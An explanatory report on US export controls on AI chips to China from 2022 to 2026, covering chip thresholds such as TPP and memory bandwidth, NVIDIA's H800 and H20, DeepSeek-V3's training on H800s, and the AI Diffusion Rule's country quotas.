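# US Export Controls on AI Chips to China, 2025–2026: Limits on Memory Bandwidth, Interconnect and Cluster Size

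## How US chip export controls work and what they measure

US export controls on AI chips require sellers to get the government's permission before sending the most powerful AI processors to China and certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. BIS issued the first of them in October 2022 and defined the controlled chips by how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data with other chips. In 2025 and 2026, the government added limits on how fast a chip can read its memory and on how much computing power a data centre abroad may provide to Chinese companies. During those two years, it also allowed some sales it had previously blocked.

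BIS gives a military reason for the controls. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it argued that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants the chips to help it surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a broader aim of limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier models, whether military or civilian. The broader description fits the rules better, since a Chinese company also needs a licence to get controlled chips for civilian uses such as a shopping assistant.

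### Who needs a licence, and how BIS decides

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows BIS to list sensitive goods and forbid anyone to ship them without authorisation. Congress also exempted the agency from the usual duty to propose a rule and invite comments before making it binding, so chip controls can change without advance notice. BIS defends this speed, arguing that Chinese buyers would have stockpiled if it had given six months' notice in 2022.

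The agency's rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), gives each kind of sensitive item a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The code for advanced AI chips is 3A090. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the code, where the item is going, who will use it and for what, and whether a standing exception applies. BIS can require a licence for an export, such as sending a chip from California to Shanghai, for a reexport, such as sending the same chip on from Singapore to Shanghai, and for a sale from one Shanghai firm to another. Many of the duties depend on what the seller knows. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller who ignores obvious warning signs cannot plead ignorance.

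According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an advisory opinion in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud, such as by renting out a chip over a network, is not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed it in 2014. That position held, with little qualification, until November 2026.

Exports that need a licence can still be approved, and how likely that is depends on the review policy. BIS publishes this policy in advance to tell applicants how it and the other agencies involved will approach a request. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant shows why it should not. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), a law firm's guide for exporters, describes this presumption as having effectively barred sales of high-end chips to China.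 Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs each application without presuming the outcome, and it can still refuse. In 2023 BIS also adopted a presumption of approval for many buyers in countries outside the US arms embargo.

License review policy affects how many companies apply, because they seldom do so when they expect to be denied. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved one group of chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions on supply, security and testing. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result.

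The regulations place countries under a US arms embargo, including China, in Country Group D:5, and the chip rules usually add Macau. Since 17 November 2023, the licence requirement has depended on the company as well as the destination, because a Chinese group could otherwise order through a subsidiary in another country. BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that a seller needs a licence whenever the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the buyer is located.

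Morgan Lewis gives the example of a customer in Singapore with a Chinese parent company and says BIS "would still" deny its order. BIS only presumes denial in such cases, though the practical difference is probably small. As a result, since January 2026 an exporter has had a better chance of getting a licence to ship certain chips from the United States to a company in Shanghai than to the same company's subsidiary in Singapore.

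The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme, moved the headquarters test from one section of the regulations to another. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, exporters could not tell whether the test still applied to the most advanced chips, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. BIS did not settle the question until 31 May 2026, when it said that the test predated the scheme and had applied throughout.

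### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

NVIDIA, the largest seller of AI chips, designs them in California and has the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) make them. A chip can go from a TSMC plant to a server factory in Asia and on to a customer without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule brings such chips under US law because they are made using US technology.

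BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out two ways a foreign-made chip can fall under US export controls. The chip can be the direct product of listed technology or software that is itself subject to US rules, such as certain design software. It can also come from a plant that is the direct product of listed US technology, or that has even one major component that is. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. Every plant that makes leading AI chips depends on some American equipment of this kind, so in practice the second rule covers all of those chips.

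The two remaining conditions are that the chip is on the control list, under 3A090 or a related code, and that it is going to a destination the rule covers. In October 2022 the destination condition centred on China. In 2023 BIS widened it to a longer list of countries, and to any company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. It later became worldwide, and according to Morrison Foerster BIS kept the worldwide scope when it rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. A chip that meets both conditions is subject to the EAR, and whether the seller needs a licence is then decided in the same way as for a chip made in the United States.

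Another clause covers technology that a Chinese company has developed for producing a chip, so a Chinese designer cannot avoid the rule by having its own design made in Taiwan. In January 2025, BIS strengthened this with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which required manufacturers to presume that a chip made on an advanced process was a controlled AI chip. A manufacturer could rebut the presumption with a specification from a designer BIS trusts or, under certain conditions, by attesting that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in NVIDIA's H100.

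### Processors, memory, links and clusters

The US chip makers' trade association, SIA (2025), describes AI hardware as computing, memory and networking. The computing part is usually a graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers developed GPUs to draw images, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Running a neural network requires much the same work, mostly multiplying and adding large grids of numbers called matrices. Chips built for this work are called AI accelerators, including those that can't draw images.

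Most of today's AI chips keep the data they work on in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips mounted beside the processor in the same package and joined to it by a very wide connection. A processor can only work on data that has reached it, so how fast it can read this memory matters separately from how much the memory holds.

A model with 70 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory. The owner has to store the weights at lower precision or split the model over several chips, which must then exchange results constantly while they work. NVLink is NVIDIA's fast connection for these exchanges. NVIDIA's HGX H100 server platform joins up to eight H100s, for a total of 640 gigabytes of memory (NVIDIA, 2024). A cluster is a large number of such servers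 networked to work on one job. The biggest clusters have hundreds of thousands of chips.

Training is the computation that produces a model. A developer starts with random weights, runs text through the network, measures the error in its predictions and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. The developer repeats this over trillions of words. Training a large model takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months. The chips have to combine their results at every step, so slow links leave them waiting for one another.

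Inference, also called serving, is running the finished model for users. It consists of a huge number of small jobs, each of which one or a few servers can handle independently. The model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The chip must read weights from memory again for every token, so memory bandwidth often limits the speed. Training overlaps with inference more than it used to, because developers now also train models by having them generate answers, which is inference, and rewarding the good ones.

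### The four measures

Total processing performance, or TPP, is the oldest of the measures still in use for setting limits, and BIS built the current definition of 3A090 around it. The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions, where one step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The 2 is there because manufacturers count each step as two operations, so anyone starting from a data sheet can skip it and multiply the advertised speed by the bit length. BIS gives the example of a chip that reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or with 300 trillion at 16.

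For the H100, NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips numbers that are zero, and it doubles the headline speed. BIS counts only dense matrices, in which the chip skips nothing. Half of 1,979 is 989.5, and

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

which is more than three times the 4,800 at which a chip enters the top category, 3A090.a. The choice of 16 bits makes no difference here. At 8 bits the H100 runs twice as fast, and 1,979 × 8 is again 15,832. Where the results do differ between precisions, the seller must use the highest. TPP is a theoretical maximum in any case, and real software gets well below it.

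Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Only dies made with modern, non-planar transistors count. The measure is meant to catch small chips that a buyer could combine. The H100's die covers about 814 square millimetres, so its density is a little over 19. If a company split the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold. But each chip's density would still be about 19, and 3A090.a also covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Ten equal chips, with a TPP of 1,583 each, would fall below the 1,600 threshold, but a buyer would have to connect ten times as many chips.

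BIS has a lower category, 3A090.b, for weaker data-centre chips with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Chips for other uses, such as gaming, fall outside both categories unless their TPP reaches 4,800.

Neither of these figures measures memory or links. The January 2026 rule defines the measures for both. BIS defines total DRAM bandwidth as "the aggregate memory bandwidth in gigabytes per second" between the chip and its dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the ordinary working memory of computers. This includes HBM, which is a form of DRAM, and memory outside the package, such as that on graphics cards. Moving memory off the package therefore doesn't exclude it from the total.

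Interconnect bandwidth is "the aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all of the IC's inputs and outputs" (an IC is an integrated circuit, or chip). Traffic to other chips in the same package does not count. "Bidirectional" means that both directions are added together, so the H100's NVLink, which carries 450 gigabytes per second each way, counts as 900. The H100's connection to the rest of the server adds another 128, bringing its legal interconnect bandwidth to 1,028 gigabytes per second. If a chip reaches some of its memory over such a link, that traffic counts only once, as either interconnect bandwidth or memory bandwidth. BIS's January 2026 rule required applicants to report interconnect bandwidth but set no ceiling on it.

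### The chips that recur

The table lists dense performance, and its link figures cover only chip-to-chip connections, as manufacturers usually advertise them. The H100 listed is the version for large servers. NVIDIA also sells a plug-in card called the H100, which has a TPP of about 12,100 and slower memory.

| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Links to other chips (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
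| NVIDIA H100 | 15,832 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 |
| NVIDIA H800 | 15,832 | 80 | 3,350 | 400 |
| NVIDIA H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 4,000 | 900 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,832 | 141 | 4,800 | 900 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 256 | 6,000 | 896 |
| NVIDIA B200 | about 36,000 | 180 | 8,000 | 1,800 |

The H100 row follows NVIDIA's data sheet. The figures for the H200, MI325X and B200 are those the makers advertise, and the figures for the H800 and H20, which NVIDIA made for Chinese buyers, are the commonly cited ones. The GB200 is a module that combines two B200-class processors with a conventional processor.

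The H100, H800 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H800's interconnect runs at less than half the speed of the H100's. Glenn Lockwood's technical notes on supercomputing hardware describe the H200 as an H100 with more and faster memory, which it reads about 43 per cent faster. The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's TPP but better memory. The limits on TPP and performance density in 3A090 restricted the H100 but not the H20.

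In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security limited case-by-case review to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It named the H200 and the MI325X as examples. The MI325X's TPP is less than one per cent below the limit. The B200 exceeds both limits.

### The rules in order

- 7 October 2022: BIS releases the first controls on advanced AI chips, supercomputers and chip-making equipment bound for China.
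- 17 November 2023: Revised chip thresholds take effect, based on TPP and performance density, along with the headquarters test.
- 2 December 2024: BIS (2024) extends the controls to high-bandwidth memory, with compliance due by 31 December.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, covering large clusters of chips worldwide and the weights of certain closed models.
- 16 January 2025: BIS (2025) adds checks for factories that make or package advanced chips.
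- April 2025: BIS tells NVIDIA by letter that it needs a licence to sell the H20 to China.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- July 2025: The US government tells NVIDIA that it will license H20 sales.
- 15 January 2026: BIS moves the H200 and comparable or weaker chips to case-by-case review for China and Macau.
- 31 May 2026: BIS confirms that the headquarters test applies worldwide.
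- 19 November 2026: BIS requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, and rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

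## October 2022 to 2024: the limit on interconnect speed and the chips designed around it

The first US rule on AI chips, the original version of 3A090, covered only chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. The score was an early form of today's TPP. BIS measured the exchange rate much as it now measures interconnect bandwidth, and it excluded traffic to "volatile memories", which include high-bandwidth memory. The rule therefore did not limit how fast a chip could read its memory.

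To make small evasions difficult, BIS included chips that were "programmable to have" the higher exchange rate, so a seller could not avoid the controls by slowing an H100's links in software for the buyer to speed up again. It also used the highest figures the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure for both tests. A companion entry, 4A090, covered computers containing even one such chip. BIS said it would review most license applications under a presumption of denial, and it expected about 1,600 more applications a year. The chip entries took effect on 21 October 2022, two weeks after BIS released the rule.

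### The A800 and H800

NVIDIA's leading chips exceeded both limits. The A100, on sale since 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 4,992. It exchanges 600 gigabytes per second over NVLink and another 64 over its connection to the rest of the server. In November 2022 NVIDIA disclosed a version for China, the A800, with the same processing power but NVLink cut to 400 gigabytes per second. In March 2023 it announced the H800, a version of the H100 modified in the same way. The H800 exchanges 400 gigabytes per second over NVLink and 128 over its server connection, or 528 in all. That is below 600, so NVIDIA could sell it to China without a licence even though its TPP was far above the processing limit.

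NVIDIA could have reduced processing power instead. A cut of 4 per cent would have been enough for the A100, but getting the H100 below 4,800 would have required a cut of 70 per cent, and a buyer would have needed more than three of the reduced chips to replace one H100. Slower links did much less harm to the H100's usefulness, at least for buyers who could organise their work around them.

### Why training needs fast links

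Training takes far more memory than storing the finished model. For every weight, the chips also hold a gradient, which indicates which way and how strongly to adjust the weight, and running averages of past gradients. The total is commonly about 16 bytes per weight. A model with 671 billion weights would need about 10,700 gigabytes, the entire memory of 134 H800s, not counting the text being processed. The developer therefore has to split the model across chips, and each way of splitting it creates different traffic between them.

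One method, tensor parallelism, splits individual matrices across chips. Each chip calculates part of a layer's result, and the chips must combine their parts before starting the next layer. They do this several times per layer, so developers usually keep the pieces within one server, where the links are fastest. Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different chips, which pass intermediate results from one to the next. The chips send less data this way, but those holding the last layers are idle until the first results reach them.

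Developers also train several copies of the model at once on different text (data parallelism). At the end of each step, the copies have to average their gradients so that they all make the same adjustment to their weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, each copy has 140 gigabytes of gradients, at 16 bits per number, to share.

A mixture-of-experts model adds another kind of traffic between chips. It contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, which saves a great deal of calculation. But the experts sit on different chips, so in nearly every layer each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the outputs have to travel back.

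How much the H800's slower links matter depends on whether the chips can calculate while the data moves. Suppose one chip has to send a gigabyte to another in the same server. Half of the advertised NVLink speed is available in each direction, so the times are:

H100: 1 GB ÷ 450 GB/s = 2.2 milliseconds

H800: 1 GB ÷ 200 GB/s = 5.0 milliseconds

If the chip calculates for five milliseconds between transfers and waits during each one, an H100 is busy 69 per cent of the time and an H800 only 50 per cent. The same job therefore takes 38 per cent longer on the H800, despite its equal processing power. If the developer instead has the chip do other calculations during each transfer, the slower links don't delay the job, because the H800's transfers take five milliseconds, the same as its calculations, and both chips stay busy all the time.

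The H100 and H800 send data between servers at the same speed. A fast network card of the period carried 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, so either chip would take 20 milliseconds to send a gigabyte. The 2022 limit led NVIDIA to slow the traffic inside each server, but traffic between servers was already much slower and well within the limit.

### How DeepSeek trained on the H800

The best-documented test of the H800 is the training of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 with weights anyone can download. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s in 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). The main training run, over 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.664 million of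 these hours. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and the final training that turned it into an assistant took 5,000. Divided among 2,048 chips, the main run's GPU-hours come to 1,301 hours per chip, or about 54 days.

The widely quoted cost of $5.576 million is the total GPU hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 per hour. DeepSeek excluded the cost of its earlier research and its experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also doesn't measure the cost of buying the chips and building the cluster.

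Zhao, Deng and other DeepSeek engineers (2025) report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that they avoided tensor parallelism during training because it depends heavily on the links NVIDIA had slowed. To make up some of the lost speed, they gave each eight-chip server eight 400-gigabit network cards. Without tensor parallelism, each chip had to hold more of the model, so they had to find ways to save memory.

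DeepSeek also limited how many servers each token's data is sent to. DeepSeek-V3 sends every token to eight experts chosen for it and one that all tokens share. The eight chosen experts could be on eight different servers, so DeepSeek restricted the choice to experts on at most four. The token's data crosses the network once per server, and NVLink then distributes it among the chips there. Even on the H800, NVLink is four times as fast as a network card. *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's models, points out that this restriction reduces communication while still allowing the developer to add more experts.

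By DeepSeek's account, exchanging data among experts on different servers still took about as long as the calculation, so chips that waited for each exchange would have been idle about half the time. To prevent this, the company developed a scheduling method called DualPipe, which divides the training text into small batches and feeds them into the pipeline from both ends. While a chip calculates on one batch, the data for another is in transit. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes the remaining delay as near zero.

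The method left less of each chip for computation, because DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing blocks, about 15 per cent, to manage communication. DualPipe also requires two copies of the model's parameters, which takes up memory. Later work found that feeding batches from both ends was unnecessary, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025).

A rough check using published figures suggests that the chips did not spend most of their time waiting for data. Zhao and colleagues put the work of training at about 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations for the main run. At their advertised 16-bit speed, the chips could have done 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in the hours DeepSeek used, so they reached about 39 per cent of that speed. They used a smaller share of their full capacity, because they did much of the work at 8 bits, where an H800 is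 twice as fast.

DeepSeek-V3 matched leading closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a range of benchmarks in the company's own tests. The limit BIS set in 2022 on link speed was therefore not enough to keep a capable Chinese developer from training a model close to the best of its day. The limit probably required extra engineering time and tied up some processing blocks in moving data instead of calculating. DeepSeek published no matching run on H100s, so the size of these effects is unknown. Some of the engineering would have helped on H100s too, because the network between H100 servers is no faster than the one between H800 servers.

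The result may also not hold for larger clusters. A cluster of 2,048 chips was small for the time, when the largest companies had tens or even hundreds of thousands. The slow links might have been a bigger problem for a model without experts that its developer could group by server. And because the H800 kept all of the H100's speed at the low precisions used in AI training, DeepSeek-V3 is no evidence that a limit on processing power would fail.

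Links also affect how quickly a model of this kind can answer. Zhao and colleagues worked through an ideal case in which each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token is a list of about 7,000 numbers. The chips send it to nine experts at one byte per number and collect the results at two bytes per number. Over a 50-gigabyte network card, the two transfers take

(1 + 2) bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ÷ 50 GB/s = 121 microseconds

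The system alternates between two batches, so each of the model's 61 layers takes twice as long, and a complete token takes 14.8 milliseconds. This limits each user to about 67 tokens per second, however fast the processors are. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 chips at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, and the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens per second. The engineers stress that this figure is theoretical and that they have not tested it, but it suggests that a limit on link speed would reduce performance more with newer equipment. BIS counts both directions, which puts the NVL72's links at 1,800 gigabytes per second, three times the 2022 limit.

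### Why BIS dropped the interconnect test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the interconnect test more than a year before DeepSeek-V3 appeared. Its press release of 17 October 2023, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), announced that it was removing interconnect bandwidth as a parameter for identifying restricted chips. According to the accompanying rule, BIS did this because it had learned that some chips not covered by the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those that were. That description fits the A800 and H800, which both needed a licence once processing power alone was enough to bring a chip under control.

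The new text of 3A090 contains no test of transfer rate, although BIS wrote elsewhere in the rule, in reply to a comment about how to calculate the rate, that it was retaining the parameter in 3A090. A transfer rate of 150 gigabytes per second remains in a different entry, 3A991.p, which covers far weaker chips and by itself requires a licence only for a few destinations such as Iran and North Korea.

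To stop buyers from combining many small chips, BIS added performance density as a criterion and created the two categories that 3A090 still has, 3A090.a for the strongest chips and 3A090.b for weaker data-centre chips. For most 3A090.b chips, sellers could notify BIS of a shipment to China instead of applying for a licence. BIS then had 25 days to decide whether the sale could go ahead or needed a licence. The same procedure applied to a few powerful gaming chips.

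BIS also settled how to count processing power, after companies complained that "operations" had no agreed meaning in the industry. The 2022 rule used the longest bit length of any input or output. AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results in 32 bits, so an exporter could read the rule as doubling a chip's score. The 2023 formula, which BIS developed with a committee of industry advisers, uses only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied.

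The table compares five NVIDIA chips under the two rules. The interconnect column gives the sum of each chip's NVLink speed and the speed of its server connection. The densities are calculated from assumed die areas of 826 square millimetres for the A100 and A800 and 814 for the other three.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Interconnect (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
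| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 664 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 464 | Outside | Licence needed |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 1,028 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 528 | Outside | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 1,028 | Outside | Outside |

### How the H20 stayed below the new limits

NVIDIA responded with the H20, which reverses the compromise of the H800: its links are as fast as the H100's, but its processing power is much lower. The chip performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and

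148 × 16 = 2,368

Dividing this by 814 square millimetres gives a performance density of 2.91. The H20 is far from the stronger category, since its TPP is about half of 4,800 and its density about half of 5.92. It is much closer to the weaker one. A data-centre chip with a density of 1.6 or more falls under 3A090.b once its TPP reaches 2,400, and the H20's TPP is 32 short of that, or just over 1 per cent. The H20 would also fall under 3A090.b at its present TPP if its density were 10 per cent higher, at 3.2.

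This design depends on a large die. A chip with a TPP of 2,368 needs more than 740 square millimetres to keep its density below 3.2. BIS counts the whole area of a modern logic die, including circuits the manufacturer has disabled. NVIDIA could therefore start from the large H100 design, disable much of its computing capacity and still use the full area to calculate density. A company that built a smaller, cheaper chip with the same processing power would have needed to notify BIS or get a licence.

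Neither of the 2023 measures covers memory or links, and NVIDIA also made full use of this. The H20 reads its memory about 19 per cent faster than the H100. Relative to processing power, it has almost eight times as much memory bandwidth and almost seven times as much interconnect bandwidth as the H100. The H20 would not have needed a licence under the 2022 rule either, because that rule applied only to chips that exceeded both of its limits. The H20's links exceed 600 gigabytes per second, but its processing score is below 4,800.

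For training, the reduction in processing power is much harder to work around than slow links, because a developer can schedule slow transfers to run during calculations but still has to do all the calculations. Matching the TPP of one H800 takes 6.7 H20s. To repeat DeepSeek-V3's 54-day main run in the same time, a developer would need about 13,700 H20s in place of 2,048 H800s, if the chips were equally well used. With only 2,048 H20s, the run would take about a year. A developer can compensate by buying more chips, but then also has to pay for the power, buildings and network to run them.

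The H20 is a much stronger chip for generating text, where memory speed often matters more than calculation speed. In December 2024 BIS began to control high-bandwidth memory sold separately, but it did not require a licence for the H20 itself until April 2025.

### The first limit on cluster size

All of these tests apply to single chips, but the October 2022 rule also limited supercomputers. BIS defined a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at double precision (64-bit numbers), or 200 petaflops at single precision (32-bit numbers), within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.

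The space is equal to 400 equipment racks, each four feet wide, four feet deep and six and a half feet high, which together cover 6,400 square feet of floor. It can include gaps between the racks and can extend across adjacent floors of a building. An operator could in theory stay below the limit by spreading the chips out, but this would be impractical. According to NVIDIA's data sheet, an H100 reaches 67 teraflops, or 0.067 petaflops, at double precision, so 1,493 of them count as a supercomputer. Spread over 400 racks, that is fewer than four chips per rack, while one standard server holds eight.

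Anyone who knew that an item would go into such a machine in China needed a licence. There were no exceptions, and applications faced a presumption of denial. The requirement extended to parts for maintaining, repairing or upgrading a supercomputer. It also covered many chips too weak to fall under 3A090, down to 8 trillion operations per second. An exporter that could otherwise sell H800s to a Chinese company without a licence in 2023 needed one if it knew they were for a supercomputer.

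BIS's definition uses performance measures that suit scientific computing better than AI. Physicists use double precision for simulations, including those of nuclear explosions. AI developers train mostly at 16 or 8 bits, which the definition doesn't count. In the same rule, BIS tightened controls on 28 Chinese organisations, including seven national supercomputing centres, and restated its belief that four of the 28 were involved with machines used for nuclear explosive activities.

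A chip maker can therefore remove most of the capacity BIS measures with little effect on AI customers. NVIDIA cut the H800's double-precision speed to about one teraflop but left its single-precision speed at 67 teraflops. It takes 2,986 H800s to reach 200 petaflops, BIS's single-precision threshold for a supercomputer. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s reach only 137 petaflops, although they can perform more than 4,000 at 8 bits. These single-precision figures leave out TF32, a mode in which the chip accepts 32-bit numbers but shortens them before multiplying. The definition does not mention such modes, but if TF32 were included, about 400 H800s would be enough.

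Companies also told BIS that the limit was hard to apply. One said that a Chinese operator could buy a computer below the threshold and quietly enlarge it later with parts from other suppliers. BIS replied in 2023 that exporters should look at the information they received in the normal course of business, and that it did not expect them to collect a statement from every computer user in China. It said it would add more supercomputer operators to its list of restricted organisations. It also extended the control, which already covered China and Macau, to the other countries under a US arms embargo.

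Another comment was that a Chinese customer could use a supercomputer in another country, possibly even the United States, over the internet without importing any chips. BIS replied that it shared the concern and asked the public how it should regulate rented computing power.

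## January to May 2025: quotas on computing power by country and company

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS first tried to cap the total computing power that most of the world could buy. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send chips in 3A090.a, the stronger category, to any country. It also set quotas in aggregate TPP, the sum of all the chips' TPP. The rule took effect on 13 January, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. On 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the quotas never restricted anyone.

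### Why BIS wanted to limit totals

Until then, a company in Malaysia or Poland could buy any number of H100s without a US licence, as long as neither it nor its parent was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. It could then resell the chips to a smuggler, or keep them and rent them to a Chinese developer, and BIS did not treat renting as an export. Stricter limits per chip would not have closed either route, because those limits determined which chips needed a licence for China, not how many a Malaysian company could buy. Fortune (2025) described the rule as an attempt to stop China from getting advanced AI through third countries.

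A national quota limits how many chips people in a country can smuggle or rent out. But it doesn't distinguish between uses, so a chip in a Malaysian hospital counts as much toward the quota as one that a Chinese company rents.

More broadly, BIS wanted the rule to keep the largest clusters, and the weights of the most capable closed models, in countries and companies the US government trusted. It cited intelligence assessments that advanced models could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. It also accepted that the same models could bring large benefits in the hands of companies it had vetted.

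### Three groups of countries

The first group consisted of the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company located and headquartered in this group could receive chips without a licence or quota. It had to sign a one-time certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips on to companies outside the group without permission.

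The third group was China, the other D:5 countries and Macau. BIS kept its presumption of denial for them and also applied it to their companies' subsidiaries elsewhere.

Every other country was in the middle group, including close partners such as Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel. BIS (2025) allocated each of these countries 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 to 2027. BIS would presume approval of licence applications until a country reached its allocation, and would then deny them. Chips exported before 2025 did not count towards the allocation. Applicants had to submit a purchase order, which made it harder to reserve part of a quota without a real sale.

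Dividing the allocation by the TPP of an H100 gives

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 49,899

or about 49,900 H100s over three years. A country could have its allocation raised by up to 100 per cent by giving the US government assurances.

A separate exception for small orders let one recipient get up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. BIS defined the recipient as the ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. Sellers had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP, about 200 H100s. Orders under the exception did not reduce the country's allocation, which covered only licensed chips.

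The 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 have an aggregate TPP of about 32.4 million. A country's allocation would have covered 24 such clusters. A single company using the small-order exception could have bought 83 per cent of such a cluster in one year and the rest the following January. The exception helped universities and ordinary businesses, but a front company could also have used it to buy a useful training cluster by signing a false certificate.

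### Larger allowances for approved operators

Companies that wanted to build large data centres in the middle group of countries could apply for one of two kinds of validated end user status, which BIS grants to buyers it has vetted in advance.

Universal status was for companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies. They could build in any country outside the third group without applying for a licence each time. But they could place no more than 25 per cent of their total AI computing power outside the first group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American company with a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in India, well above India's own allocation.

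National status was also open to companies from the middle group. It covered one country at a time and came with an allowance that grew from 633,000,000 TPP in early 2025 to 5,064,000,000 in 2027. All the quarterly figures are exact multiples of 15,825, which suggests that BIS started from round numbers of H100s, from 40,000 to 320,000, and counted each chip at slightly below its actual TPP.

The table converts the main limits at 15,832 TPP per H100 and about 36,000 per B200.

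| Limit | Million TPP | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per recipient per year | 26.9 | 1,700 | 750 |
| Country allocation, 2025–2027 | 790 | 49,900 | 21,900 |
| Country allocation, doubled | 1,580 | 99,800 | 43,900 |
| National operator, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 | 17,600 |
| National operator, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| National operator, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 269,900 | 118,700 |
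| National operator, 2027 | 5,064 | 319,900 | 140,700 |

The country allocation limited a country's total chips much less than it appears to, because it mainly restricted buyers without approval. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explained that chips going to either kind of approved operator would not count against the allocation. By 2027, one national operator could have owned more than six times as many chips as its host country's basic allocation, and a country could have had several such operators.

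As conditions of approval, operators had to meet a US government standard for sensitive data, have no windows in server areas, and have either guards on constant patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. They had to account for their chips twice a year, including any they had lost or resold. National operators also had to give BIS a list of their customers and show how they could prove that the chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.

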